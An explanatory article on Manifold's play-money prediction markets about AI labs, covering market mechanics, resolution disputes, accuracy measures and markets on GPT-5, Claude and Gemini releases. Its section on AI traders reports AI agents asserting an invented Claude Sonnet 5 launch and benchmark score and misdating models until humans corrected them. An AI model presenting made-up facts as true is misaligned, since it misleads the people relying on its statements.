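# Manifold's prediction markets on AI labs: GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and the OpenAI board crisis

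## How a Manifold market on an AI lab works

Manifold is a website where people bet play money on questions that other users write. Austin Chen and the brothers James and Stephen Grugett founded it in December 2021. Its questions range from elections to users' private plans, and many are about companies that build AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. People bet on when a new model will come out, whose model will top a ranking, and who will run a company. Each question is a market whose current price serves as an estimate of how likely the answer is. A trader who thinks the estimate is wrong can profit by placing a bet that moves it.

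Manifold's play money is mana (Ṁ). A new account starts with Ṁ1,000, according to Manifold's FAQ, and users can earn more or buy it. To open a market, the creator writes a question, sets a closing date and adds resolution criteria, the rules for what counts as each answer. The creator also pays a fee in mana, all of which goes into the pool that others trade against. Trading stops when the market closes, but shares pay out only at resolution, when the creator declares the answer. Each share in the right answer pays Ṁ1, and the other shares pay nothing.

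The criteria for a question about a lab can be long. Manifold's *Will GPT-5 be released before Jan 2026?* required OpenAI's model to be available to any paying customer, or free to everyone, in at least four of nine listed countries. A text-only version would count, but a smaller model released ahead of the full one would not.

### A trade of 25 mana

A trader can bet without waiting for someone to take the other side. Manifold first matches the bet against limit orders, standing offers from other users to bet at a stated price. Any unmatched part goes to an automated market maker, a formula that always quotes a price. Manifold's *Guide to YES/NO markets* (2022) explains that the market maker holds a pool of YES and NO shares and keeps a weighted geometric mean of the two quantities constant, a design inspired by the cryptocurrency exchange Uniswap. With equal weights, this keeps their product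 constant. According to a user's post on Manifold, yes/no markets still used this design in October 2025.

Suppose the pool holds 100 YES and 100 NO shares. The product is 10,000, and the price of YES (the NO shares divided by all shares in the pool) is 50%. A trader bets Ṁ25 on YES. The market maker turns the Ṁ25 into 25 YES and 25 NO shares, since one YES and one NO share together are always worth Ṁ1, and adds them to the pool, which now holds 125 of each. To bring the product back to 10,000, it gives the trader 45 YES shares, leaving 80 in the pool. The new price of YES is 125/205, or about 61%.

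Ignoring any fees, the trader has paid about Ṁ0.56 a share. If the market resolves YES, the shares pay Ṁ45, a gain of Ṁ20, and if it resolves NO, the trader loses the Ṁ25. So the bet makes sense only if the trader thinks the chance of YES is above 56%. Later bets do not change that payout, but they do change the price at which the trader can sell early. If other traders push the price to 80%, the trader can sell the 45 shares back at the formula's price, for about Ṁ34.6. That is less than a YES would pay, but the trader no longer risks a loss.

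A bet moves the price less in a larger pool. With 1,000 shares of each kind, the same Ṁ25 would have moved the price only from 50% to 51.2%. A ten-point jump in a thin market may therefore come from one person's small bet.

### The forms these questions take

The simplest markets are yes/no questions. A market can also list several answers, only one of which can win, so their probabilities must add up to 100%. Manifold's *When will GPT 5 be released?* listed individual months this way, and at one point before the release traders gave May 2025 a 29% chance, June 19% and July 15%. Answers can also be independent, with each one a separate yes/no question under a shared title. A question about which labs will release a model this month needs this form because more than one might.

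Markets on release dates are often set up as a deadline series, a set of linked yes/no questions on whether an event will happen before each of several dates. In about April 2025, traders in the GPT-5 series put the chance of a release before August at 46% and before September at 70%. The second figure includes the first, so the difference, 24%, is the chance they gave to a release in August.

Subtracting one deadline's price from another's requires prices from the same moment and markets with the same criteria. Errors in the two prices can also add up, so if each is two points off, the difference can be four points off. In the same series, the prices for "before December" and "before January" were both 91%, which implies no chance of a release in December, while the implied chance for January was 4%. Thin trading is a more likely explanation than traders really believing that a December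 release was impossible. A later deadline should never have a lower price than an earlier one. If it does, a trader can buy YES on the later date and NO on the earlier one without risking a loss, regardless of when the model is released.

### Who settles a market

The market's creator decides how it resolves and may use judgment. The creator can also resolve a yes/no market to a percentage. At 50%, the 45 shares in the example would pay Ṁ22.50, a small loss. Creators can bet in their own markets, so some promise in the description not to.

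Moderators step in when the creator is absent or the decision is disputed. Under Manifold's written moderator rules, a creator counts as inactive after two weeks without a bet, a comment or a new market. If the answer is obvious, a moderator may resolve an inactive creator's market directly, while an active creator first gets a message and a day to respond. Unclear cases, such as a market on Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT whose creator left, take longer. Moderators try to reach the creator, for a couple of months if necessary. If they can't, three moderators may resolve the market if they all agree that the evidence favors one answer strongly enough. Otherwise, they resolve it N/A.

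Moderators can overturn a creator's resolution only if everyone agrees that it is wrong under the criteria. If the creator's reading is defensible, "even if poorly", moderators can object in the comments but must let the resolution stand. A creator who gains heavily from an ambiguous resolution gets a warning the first time, unless the fraud is very obvious. Manifold's *Guidance for running a market* still forbids creators to exploit technicalities in their own markets and requires them to clarify vague criteria.

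Resolving a market as N/A cancels it. Traders get their stakes back, and anyone who sold at a profit beforehand has to return the profit, so the trader who left with Ṁ34.6 would give up Ṁ9.6. An older version of Manifold's FAQ allowed creators to choose N/A, but now only moderators and staff can. Some traders want it used less. In Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, one user argued that when a creator disappears, the answer is unknown, not void, and that moderators should pay out at a fair estimate of what the creator would have decided. The market price is the obvious estimate, but traders could manipulate it once they knew it would decide the payout, so the user suggested using the price from before anyone knew the creator had gone.

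The two big real-money sites settle questions differently. At Kalshi, a staff member decides, according to *Mantic Monday*, a column on the blog Astral Codex Ten. At Polymarket, holders of a cryptocurrency vote, and those on the losing side forfeit their stake to the winners. Disputes arise on these sites too. Kalshi once settled a question about the size of the Oscars audience using a newspaper's first figure, although the paper published a higher one the next day. However long the rules are, according to the column, "you just can't specify every possible state of the world beforehand".

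Gaps in a Manifold market's rules get filled while trading goes on. After a trader in the exact-month GPT-5 market asked what would happen if OpenAI named its next model GPT-Orion, a naming rule was copied from an older question. Since early 2025, when a creator answers a question in the comments, an AI tool may add a dated note to the description under the label "AI summary of creator comment". The tool misses some answers, so a trader who reads only the description can miss a ruling. *What percentage of my comments to this market will became an update* (2025), a Manifold market on how often this happens, resolved at 50% because half of the relevant comments had become notes.

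The notes can significantly change what people are betting on. A student planning to test whether Polymarket is more accurate than Manifold opened a market on the result. In April 2025, after people had started betting, Manifold's tool added a note that the test would leave out markets with clearly manipulated resolutions.

### Mana and cash

Users have never been able to convert mana into cash, but they could donate it to charity at a fixed rate. Manifold's *Community FAQ* of 2022 gave that rate as Ṁ100 to $1, for a charity of the user's choice. In April 2024 the company announced that the rate would fall to Ṁ1,000 per dollar because it was moving towards real money. Thunberg (2024), in *You probably want to donate any Manifold currency this week*, urged users to give before 1 May. "Manifold isn't working as a business", the company told users in Manifold's *Why pivot*.

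Manifold later added a second currency, sweepcash. It gave selected questions a twin market on the same page, with separate trades and possibly different odds. According to Manifold's *Sweepstakes FAQ*, adults in 46 US states could take part, staff rather than creators settled these markets, and winners could withdraw sweepcash won at resolution. Each unit was worth a dollar, less a 5% fee. Mana could not be exchanged for sweepcash. Judging by the resolved answers in a Manifold market about real-money betting, the scheme did not exist at the start of 2024 but was running on 5 November 2024 and 1 January 2025.

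Cash trading ended soon afterwards. On 12 February 2025 staff settled the cash version of Manifold's *Will Manchester City win the 2024/25 Premier League?* early, at 1%, while the mana version continued. Only cash markets closing before 3 March stayed open, and users had until 28 March to withdraw their money. In a March 2025 letter, Stephen Grugett, the chief executive, told investors that usage had been disappointing and that looser US regulation now favoured rivals such as Kalshi. He said Manifold would return to play money and try to become the leading platform for AI forecasting. *Learning Social Influence with Unobserved Attention* (2026), a paper that draws on Manifold's trading data, notes that users still cannot exchange mana for cash, though they can donate it. Offers of cash prizes on market pages date from the short period of cash trading.

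### How accurate the prices are

Arguments about accuracy often use two measures, calibration and the Brier score. Calibration measures how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. In a well-calibrated market, about 70% of the events priced at 70% occur. The Brier score is the squared difference between a probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over questions, and lower is better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

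Well-calibrated forecasts can still be of little use. If a third of all questions resolve YES, a forecaster who says 33% every time is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't show which questions are more likely to resolve YES.

Manifold has said on its market pages that its forecasts are on average within 4 percentage points of the true probability. Nobody can observe the true probability of a single event, so this presumably refers to the gap between prices and how often events happened across groups of questions. Manifold reports a Brier score of 0.174 on its *Calibration* page, based on a sample of about 90,000 trades on resolved yes/no questions with at least 15 traders. Markets with more trades count for more because the sample is drawn from trades. Manifold adds that the score may understate its accuracy, because other traders usually correct a badly priced trade at once.

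*Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* (Expertium, 2026), an outside analysis, compared prices with outcomes in resolved yes/no markets and found that the error shrank as resolution approached. On average, prices overstated the chance of YES by about 8 points three days after a market opened, about 6 points halfway through its life, and about 1 point three days before resolution. The analysis excluded markets that lasted under a week or drew fewer than three traders. Nobody could have known which markets these would be when the early prices formed, and Expertium accepted a commenter's objection that excluding them biases the result.

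The same analysis gives a skill score for AI markets, which is 1 minus the ratio of their Brier score to the Brier score from always predicting the topic's overall share of YES resolutions. A score of 0 means the markets did no better than that constant prediction, and 1 is perfect.

| Topic label on Manifold | Markets | Resolved YES | Skill, 3 days after opening | Skill, midpoint | Skill, 3 days before resolution |
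|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| chatgpt | 333 | 36.6% | 0.305 | 0.403 | 0.671 |
| openai | 1,314 | 33.6% | 0.230 | 0.402 | 0.683 |
| ai | 4,215 | 31.8% | 0.165 | 0.312 | 0.637 |
| llms | 316 | 33.5% | 0.113 | 0.323 | 0.667 |
| us-politics | 6,146 | 35.6% | 0.253 | 0.382 | 0.671 |

For the OpenAI markets, this works out to a Brier score of about 0.17 early on and 0.07 near the end, which is respectable and close to the record on US politics. But the topics overlap, because one market can carry several labels. The scores also don't establish that the markets were well calibrated, since a topic could earn them even if its prices leaned towards YES throughout. Across all topics, early prices showed almost no skill in markets that would take a year or more to resolve, which is discouraging for questions about models far in the future.

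Comparing platforms is harder because they ask different questions. One early attempt, *Predictive performance on Metaculus vs Manifold Markets*, used 64 yes/no questions that a bot had copied to Manifold from Metaculus, a site that combines users' forecasts without any betting. Metaculus had a significantly better time-averaged Brier score (0.084, against 0.107 for Manifold) and did better on 48 of the 64 questions. However, the author disclosed working for Metaculus. The questions were also not a random sample, many of them concerned the war in Ukraine, and Metaculus had many more forecasters on them.

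In 2025, wasabipesto's *Calibration City*, a project that led to the website Brier.fyi, made a larger comparison. It matched 931 markets across Kalshi, Manifold, Metaculus and Polymarket to grade the sites on the same questions. Kalshi led by a few percent, but no site won on every topic. Kalshi and Polymarket did well on sports, and Metaculus did well on science. Chen, Manifold's co-founder and a donor to the project, was "slightly peeved at how low Manifold currently ranks". The results do not show AI or technology separately. The student's test of Polymarket against Manifold, planned for at least 150 matched pairs, would have added evidence on how real-money markets compare with play-money ones. Traders gave Polymarket a 44% chance of a statistically significant win.

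None of this establishes how far to trust a price on an AI lab. Errors can cancel when topics are pooled. If prices ran ten points too high on AI questions and ten too low on an equal number of sports questions, the combined record could look perfect. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom: Domain-Specific Calibration Dynamics in Prediction Markets* (2026) instead breaks Kalshi's calibration into 216 cells. Series of markets on the same event with different deadlines also inflate the count. By April 2025, the GPT-5 series had produced 15 NO resolutions, all because OpenAI had not released the model. A track record also covers only questions that have ended. Ryan Kidd, who gave $2,000 to wasabipesto's project, worried that short, closed markets poorly represent the long-range AI questions that interested him most, and wasabipesto agreed.

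The traders differ too. According to Grugett's letter, a significant fraction of Manifold's active users worked at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some people at those companies may know a launch date before the public does, which could make prices in markets on labs more accurate than the site's average, at least in the last days before an announcement.

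## Release dates: GPT-5, Claude 4 and Claude 5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, months later than traders on Manifold had first expected. In September 2024, traders in *By when will OpenAI broadly release the model expected to be called GPT-5?*, a deadline series from the account ManifoldAI, put the chance of a release before February 2025 at 43% and before March at 62%. The series description gave the expected release as "sometime this year or early next year", which may have encouraged them.

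By July 2025 the series had grown from 354 traders to 599, and the odds of a release were much higher. Traders on Manifold put the chance of a release at 24% before August and 75% before September, which implies a 51% chance of a release in August. A smaller market, Manifold's *GPT-5 launches before July 31, 2025?* (2025), stood at 19% in mid-July.

Forecasters on Metaculus ended up with nearly the same view. Their last forecast in *When will GPT-5 be available to the general public?* (Metaculus, 2024) had a median of 12 August, with a quarter of the probability before 3 August and a quarter after 3 September. *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (H559, 2023), an older and busier Metaculus question with about 1,200 forecasters, finished at 14 August. Only Manifold's July odds make a fair comparison with these figures, because the Metaculus forecasters had seen months of news that came out after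 Manifold's odds from September 2024 and April 2025.

### Scoring ten deadlines

The Manifold user RemNi ran another series of markets on whether GPT-5 would be released by various deadlines, and ten were still open in April 2025. GPT-5 was released on 7 August, so the correct answer was NO for the four earliest deadlines and YES for the other six.

| Deadline | Price in April 2025 | Outcome | Squared error |
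|---|---|---|---|
| Before May 2025 | 1% | NO | 0.0001 |
| Before June 2025 | 10% | NO | 0.0100 |
| Before July 2025 | 31% | NO | 0.0961 |
| Before August 2025 | 46% | NO | 0.2116 |
| Before September 2025 | 70% | YES | 0.0900 |
| Before October 2025 | 84% | YES | 0.0256 |
| Before November 2025 | 90% | YES | 0.0100 |
| Before December 2025 | 91% | YES | 0.0081 |
| Before January 2026 | 91% | YES | 0.0081 |
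| Before February 2026 | 95% | YES | 0.0025 |

The average of the last column is the Brier score, about 0.046. This is much lower (better) than the 0.174 that Manifold reports for the whole site, but the comparison makes the traders look more accurate than they were. A single release date settles all ten answers. They can turn out in only 11 ways, compared with 1,024 for ten unrelated yes/no questions, because a model released before September is also out before October and every later month. If OpenAI had delayed the release to October, two more answers would have been wrong at once and the score would have been 0.154. A near miss also adds little to the score. Someone certain of a July release would have been wrong about only one deadline and scored 0.10.

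The score also depends on which deadlines are included. ManifoldAI's six prices from September 2024 score 0.11, which seems respectable for a forecast that was off by months. But the list stopped at March 2025. If it had continued to "before August 2025", traders could not sensibly have priced the five extra deadlines below 62%, and the score would have been at least 0.23.

If August's 24% is spread evenly over the month, RemNi's prices implied that a release by about 6 August was as likely as not. That date was within a day of the actual release, but luck played a large part, since the same prices left a 30% chance of a release in September or later.

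Traders in LCBOB's exact-month market on Manifold did much worse at about the same time. They thought May was the most likely month and gave August only 10%. Their monthly odds add up to a 72% chance of a release before August, compared with 46% in RemNi's series, and give a Brier score of about 0.11 when converted to the same ten deadlines. If both sets of prices had held at once, a trader could have bought "before August" in RemNi's series for Ṁ0.46 and every month from August onwards in LCBOB's market for about Ṁ0.29, and been sure of Ṁ1 as long as the two creators agreed on what counted as GPT-5. LCBOB's odds are probably somewhat older, since they still gave April 6% when RemNi's gave it 1%, and this may explain part of the gap. LCBOB's market was also thin, with 38 traders, one of whom had recently spent Ṁ300 on May through a limit order at 60%.

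### What counts as GPT-5

None of these creators could be sure that OpenAI would call its next big model GPT-5. ManifoldAI would accept another name only if OpenAI or its chief executive, Sam Altman, made clear that this was the long-awaited model. Under the rule LCBOB borrowed, another name would count if OpenAI had permanently dropped its GPT numbering, but a model called GPT-4.5 would not. The difference could easily have mattered, because Orion, the name that had worried one of LCBOB's traders, turned out to be the codename of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025.

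Partial releases were another problem. RemNi excluded a smaller early model. If OpenAI was limiting access at the deadline, RemNi also required that most accounts that had been paying a week earlier could use the model in at least four of the listed countries. ManifoldAI excluded anonymous trials on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, and previews through Microsoft's cloud service. A trader still asked whether o1-preview, a reasoning model OpenAI released in September 2024, might count.

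In July 2025, a trader asked whether an announcement without a product would count. The creator of the 31 July market answered that people had to be able to use GPT-5. That market resolved NO on 2 August. OpenAI later announced the model and opened it to the public on the same day, under the expected name, so the finer details of the criteria did not affect how the markets resolved.

### Claude 4 and a misread rumour

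The user JoshYou offered only four answers in Manifold's market *In which quarter will Claude 4 be released?*, and the last of them, "Q2 2025 or later", won. JoshYou settled the market on 1 April 2025, after the first quarter had ended without a Claude 4, and Anthropic released the model in May. The closing price of 98% is weak evidence of foresight, because the same answer would have won if Claude 4 had taken until 2027. A trader had wished for options covering the rest of 2025, and JoshYou regretted not adding another.

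The comments contain more precise forecasts than the prices. One trader predicted March or April 2025, give or take a month, based on the gaps between Claude 2, Claude 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on Anthropic's promise of two more 3.5 models in 2024. (The comment says 2024 for the predicted date, evidently by mistake.) Another comment gave a median of about January.

Under JoshYou's rules, a model named Claude 4 counted only if Anthropic itself described it as more powerful than all its earlier models, so a small Claude 4 Haiku released first might not have counted. If Anthropic stopped numbering its models, a model that was "Claude 4 in spirit" would count. If nobody could tell which model that was, the market would resolve to the last option.

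In February 2025 a trader noticed that Anthropic's iPhone app had gained a setting for "extended thinking" and concluded that a release was imminent. A release did follow soon, but the model was Claude 3.7. The leak was good evidence about timing but poor evidence about the version number, and traders lost more a year later by overlooking that distinction.

### Picking the day for Gemini 3

In some markets, traders bet on the exact release day. The user Bayesian, who runs release-date markets on many labs, opened Manifold's *On what DAY will Gemini 3 be released?* for Google's next model. Around the start of November 2025, traders gave a 3% or 4% chance to each day from Tuesday 4 to Thursday 6 November, but only 0.4% to the Friday and 0.1% to each weekend day. They put the total chance of a release from 3 to 10 November at about 12%. They were right to expect a longer wait, as Polymarket's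 version, listed in Accrue's *What day will Gemini 3.0 be released?*, resolved to 18 November.

Bayesian advised another trader to buy whichever Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday was cheapest up to about mid-December, never pay much above 6%, and be wary of the next few days. Bayesian also said to assume that others knew something if a day's price rose above 20%. Labs do tend to release models on those weekdays. For example, Gemini 3 came out on a Tuesday and GPT-5 on a Thursday.

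A market on which day a model will be released also needs a time zone. Bayesian ruled that if the release fell on different dates in US Eastern and Pacific time, the market would resolve N/A. In response, a trader opened a side market on whether this would happen, where YES shares were soon offered at about 4% of their possible payout.

### The Sonnet 5 leak

Bayesian's Claude 5 series on Manifold, *Claude 5 (Anthropic) release date*, was far bigger, with 323 traders and Ṁ460,000 in trades by May 2026. Fifteen of its deadlines had resolved NO by then, including February 4, 5, 6, 8 and 15, 2026.

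Those dates came from a leak. *Anthropic “Fennec” leak signals imminent Claude Sonnet 5 launch* (Çıtak, 2026) reported that a model identifier had surfaced that combined the name claude-sonnet-5 with the date 3 February. Traders took the leak seriously, and prediction markets hovered around 80% for a Sonnet 5 release, according to Manifold's *Was sonnet 5 meant to be released instead of Opus 4.6?* (2026). On the evening of 3 February, the creator of a set of Manifold side bets on the new model's features was ready to close them that night if the model did not appear within an hour or two.

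Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February instead. The new Sonnet model that followed on 17 February was also version 4.6 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.6*).

One theory was that Anthropic had relabelled Sonnet 5 as Opus so that it could charge two-thirds more. Traders gave this a 9% chance, but that low probability is weak evidence against the theory. As one trader pointed out, Anthropic was unlikely ever to comment on its branding decisions, so the market was unlikely to resolve YES even if the theory was true. A more ordinary explanation, that the leak was genuine and the release was delayed, fits the facts at least as well.

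Daily deadlines also created work for Bayesian. One trader asked for the 5 February answer to be settled quickly because their mana was tied up in it. Another asked whether "before 1 March" included the day itself. Someone else said that Bayesian's own trading bot now had a large position on the end-of-February deadline, which Bayesian would also settle.

### AI traders and invented releases

The leak also misled AI systems, which can trade, comment and create markets on Manifold. An AI wrote in the description of *Will Claude 5 be released before June 1?* (2026) that Claude Sonnet 5 had launched on 3 February with a record score of 82.1% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs. No such model had been released. The description also contradicted itself, because it began by saying that Anthropic had not announced Claude 5. It also said that a "Claude 5 Sonnet" would count, so a real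 launch would have made the answer YES from the first day. The 17 traders seem to have ignored the claim, and the market's probability in April was 8%.

The invented score of 82.1% spread anyway. In mid-March an AI trader cited it when buying YES at 36% in Manifold's *Will Claude Sonnet 5 exceed 85% on SWE-bench verified?*, reasoning that the model had nine months to make up the difference.

CalibratedGhosts, a group of three agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, made a longer series of mistakes. In Bayesian's market, they wrote that Anthropic had skipped Claude 4. In their own market, Manifold's *Will Anthropic release Claude 5 Opus (or equivalent next-gen flagship)* (2026), they dated Opus 4.6, the model they were running on, first to late 2025 and then to April 2025. A human supplied the correct date, February 2026. They later changed the date of Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025 to January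 2026, and the human corrected that too. They used one of these mistaken timelines to predict that a Claude 5 Opus would be released between May and July 2026. The prediction was still correct, as Opus 5 came out on 24 July.

Other errors came from faulty reasoning. An AI trader named Terminator2 bought NO on a June release of Claude 5, reasoning that Opus 4.6 had just shipped and a new generation usually comes 6 to 12 months after the current flagship. A human replied that by this logic every small update would push the next big release back by another 6 to 12 months. A different Claude agent, claiming some structural insight as a Claude model, expected Claude 5 in the last quarter of 2026 at the earliest.

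One AI trader did reasonably well in Manifold's *Claude 5 released before March 31?*. It checked Anthropic's list of models, saw no Sonnet 5 there, and held NO when the price was 42%. The forecasts that went wrong often relied on a remembered or second-hand release history, which checking Anthropic's website would have corrected.

### Fable 5 and the name "Claude 5"

In May 2026, traders in Bayesian's series put the chance of Claude 5 at 6% before June, 23% before July, 41% before August and 47% before September. Polymarket's odds were similar. In late April, its price for a release by the end of June was about 20 to 22 cents, according to Orrery's *Will Claude 5 be released by June 30, 2026?*

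In the market CalibratedGhosts had created, however, the May price was 90% for a release before October. The extra month explains little of the gap between 47% and 90%. The rules differed more, because CalibratedGhosts would accept the next flagship after Opus 4.6 "by whatever name", while Bayesian accepted other names only for a model that people generally expected to be called Claude 5. The rules of another market, Manifold's *Anthropic's Claude 5 released before 4/20*, required the model to be explicitly branded Claude 5 but also allowed other names for the expected model. The deadline passed before anyone had to resolve that conflict.

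On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. According to *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026), it belonged to the "Mythos" class, a level of capability that Anthropic had at first considered too dangerous for general release. Anthropic provided the same underlying model, with some safeguards removed, to selected partners as Claude Mythos 5.

By then traders expected the launch. Kalshi's traders gave a 62% chance to "Claude 5 or greater" before July, according to a copy of Solflare's *When will Anthropic release Claude 5?* saved the day before. The odds for later deadlines were inconsistent, with "before September" at 99% and "before October" at 88%, and the rules named OpenAI as the source for verifying a release by Anthropic. Manifold also had a market on the new name, *Claude Fable released by June 17?* (2026). An AI trader there estimated a 97%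 chance, citing a press report, traces of the model spotted by online observers, and the several kinds of access that would count as a release. It bet Ṁ250 at 96% to win about Ṁ10. A human who thought a release by then "heavily unlikely" had put Ṁ4 on NO. The market resolved YES the same day.

Whether Fable 5 was also "Claude 5" is harder to say. It had the number 5, it was stronger than anything Anthropic had made generally available, and anyone could use it without an invitation, as Bayesian's rules required. But Bayesian ran a separate market on Mythos, which suggests that traders regarded Mythos as a different product. In May they had given 77% to "Mythos" in Manifold's *What will "Mythos-class" model be called?* The Opus and Sonnet lines had also not yet reached 5. By Willison's account, models named Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 were in use by late July.

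Fable 5 probably counts as Claude 5, since the rule allowed for a change of name and this was the first public Claude with a 5 in its name. On that reading, the 23% chance traders gave to a release before July was a poor forecast, with a squared error of 0.59. On the strict reading, Claude 5 still arrived before August, which traders had given a 41% chance. Either way, they expected the release too late, whereas in 2024 they had expected GPT-5 too early.

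Three days after the launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explained that the company had to cut off every customer to comply. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The government was concerned about a technique for getting round the model's safeguards, but Anthropic considered the issue minor. The controls ended on 30 June, and access returned worldwide the next day. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) described the result as a "fragile truce" between the two sides.

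The suspension should not affect most release-date markets, because their rules require public access before a deadline but set no minimum for how long it must last. It did lead to a new market on Manifold (2026), where traders in mid-June gave a 78% chance that Anthropic would announce the return of public access by 31 July. A return that excluded foreign customers would not have counted, but the July relaunch included them.

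### Benchmarks instead of names

The user Robincvgr had tried to avoid arguments over names in the market *When will a Claude Mythos Preview-level coding model be available*. A model from any company could qualify by matching Mythos Preview, the restricted model Anthropic had given to security partners in April, on at least three of five coding benchmarks. The thresholds were exact, such as 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, and only official leaderboard scores counted. The winning month would be the one in which the model was released, even if its scores appeared later.

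In April, traders gave June, which turned out to be the correct month, a 32% chance. By May, just before Fable 5 came out, they had lowered it to 20% and raised "November or later" from 14% to 37%, according to a later copy on Manifold.

The design depends on benchmarks that can fall out of use, so Robincvgr added rules for when fewer than three are still maintained. A model can also be available for weeks before a leaderboard accepts its results. Robincvgr added an exception under which the market would resolve immediately, without any scores, if Anthropic released Mythos Preview or something it presented as an equal or better successor. Fable 5 seems to fit this exception, so the market could resolve based on Anthropic's description of its own product. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as an upgrade to Mythos Preview and said that Fable 5 performed effectively the same as Mythos 5 in more than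 95% of sessions. In the rest, on subjects such as cybersecurity and biology, an older model answered instead.

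## Gemini against ChatGPT: markets on which model is best

Traders agree much less on whether a model beats its rivals than on whether a lab has released it, so a creator who asks which model is best has to choose how to settle the question. Some creators on Manifold decide the answer themselves. Others use the Arena leaderboard, a public ranking of chatbots that began as LMSYS Chatbot Arena and was later renamed LMArena.

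### How the Arena ranks models

A visitor to the Arena types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The Arena uses all the votes to estimate each chatbot's strength with a statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model, as Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. The method accounts for which opponents each chatbot faced, because a simple count of wins would favour those that met weak ones.

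On the Arena's scale, a model rated d points above another should win about 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their contests, ignoring ties. A 100-point lead means winning 64% of them, and a 10-point lead just over 51%.

Every score has a margin of error because the number of votes is limited, and the leaderboard's "Rank (UB)" column allows for this. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose likely range lies entirely above its own. If the two highest-scoring models are a Google model at 1,400 and an OpenAI model at 1,395, each give or take 6 points, their ranges overlap and both rank first.

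A setting called style control can also change the ranking. People tend to vote for longer answers with more headings and lists, so style control estimates this effect and removes it from the scores. If Google leads with the setting on and OpenAI leads with it off, two markets on the "top" model that use different settings can resolve to different companies on the same day.

### Did Google catch up in 2024?

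On a December 2023 episode of the technology podcast *Hard Fork*, Casey Newton predicted with medium confidence that Google would close the gap with OpenAI within a year. His co-host, Kevin Roose, ran a Manifold market on the prediction, *Will Google mostly catch up to OpenAI in LLM quality*, which drew 807 traders and Ṁ210,000 in trades. Under its description, the market would resolve YES if, at the end of 2024, Google's best model was roughly equivalent to OpenAI's best public one and Google's AI products had cut into ChatGPT's share of the consumer chatbot market.

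Roose resolved the market NO because Google had met only the first condition. He accepted that condition as met because an experimental model, Gemini-Exp-1206, topped the Arena leaderboard, although one trader thought OpenAI's o1 was better. But he saw no appreciable loss of market share for ChatGPT, and did not count the Gemini summaries that Google puts in its search results.

A trader then asked Roose to reconsider because Google's Play Store showed "50M+" downloads for Gemini and "100M+" for ChatGPT. These figures are weak evidence. The store reports downloads in wide bands, with "50M+" covering 50 to 100 million and "100M+" covering 100 to 500 million, so Gemini could have had anywhere from a tenth of ChatGPT's downloads to nearly as many. The figures are also running totals for Android phones, so they show how large Gemini had become but not whether it had taken any of ChatGPT's share.

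An earlier argument for YES had the same weakness. A trader pointed out that Gemini got about 25% as much traffic as ChatGPT, and that OpenAI's best model beat Google's only 50.66% of the time, equivalent to a lead of less than 5 points. The trader thought the market would resolve YES if it ended that day and wondered whether 40% was the right price.

The argument for NO was based on the change in Gemini's share over the year. One trader said it had fallen from 17% to 13%, and another said it had started at 16%. Neither named a source, but if they were roughly right, Google had not cut into ChatGPT's share under any interpretation.

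Traders also argued about the title, which was about whether Google would "neutralize ChatGPT's lead". One trader took this to mean that Gemini had to match or overtake ChatGPT. Bayesian, who created many of the release-date markets, replied that the description determined the resolution and that Google could cut into ChatGPT's share without passing it. When asked how large a cut would count, Bayesian said that was up to this market's creator. The first trader sold their position because the wording was unclear. Roose did follow the description, but a clear title or a stated minimum loss of share would have prevented most of this argument.

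The creator of another Manifold market asked only whether Gemini would match GPT-4 on text benchmarks, and resolved it YES in February 2025 using scores published by Google. One trader disagreed, thinking the rules referred to the scores from Gemini's launch more than a year earlier. Those scores had been controversial because Google had tested the two models in different ways.

### What "strongly surpasses" meant in 2025

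The Manifold user Gen asked a similar question two years in a row. The first market, *Will there be an AI language model that strongly surpasses ChatGPT*, covered 2024 and drew 769 traders. A rival would win if it was "undoubtedly the most accurate, reliable, capable, and powerful" model. If people disputed which model was more powerful, a significant lead in popularity would decide. For example, a model with more than half the market would count as the best unless there was evidence that another was more accurate and powerful. If the decision became highly subjective, Gen would leave it to an expert, probably by emailing professors until one replied.

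Gen resolved that market NO and later explained that Google and OpenAI had tied for first place in the Arena and that OpenAI had won on popularity. But Roose had described a Gemini model as on top at about the same time. Both could be right, since two models can share first rank even when one has a higher score.

For 2025, Gen kept the core of the rule and linked to the old market for details. The 2025 market drew 333 traders and Ṁ280,000 in trades. Google released Gemini 3 in November. Between 27 November and 31 December, Manifold's AI tool added eleven notes summarising Gen's comments on how the market would resolve.

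Some of Gen's clarifications explained the existing rule. On 27 November Gen declined to resolve the market early despite Gemini 3's lead, because OpenAI might still release something. On 6 December Gen said that an early YES would require a model so much better that it took a huge part of ChatGPT's market share, which was then about 80%. At the end of the year, popularity would only break ties. On 8 December Gen changed the wording in the title to "at the end of 2025". The 2024 title had used "before the end of", and a trader had argued that even a brief lead during the year should therefore count. The new title better matched the year-end assessment Gen had described from the start.

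Other notes changed the rule, which had originally required a challenger to be undoubtedly better than OpenAI's models. From 8 December, Gen planned to resolve YES unless OpenAI released a model showing that it had never really fallen behind. When OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, Gen said it would face a harder test because OpenAI had had the most time to prepare it. Even if GPT-5.2 was a very close number one and nobody could tell which model was better, Gen would "probably still resolve YES", according to the tool's note. Under the original rule, the market would have resolved NO in that case, because a dispute over which model was better went to the more popular one, which was clearly ChatGPT.

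Gen's reasons also changed. According to the market's description, ChatGPT had won in 2024 on popularity after a tie with Google. According to a note of 11 December, OpenAI had won despite a small lead for Claude, because it had not released a model for a while. The tool may have summarised Gen badly, but traders relying on the notes had two different precedents.

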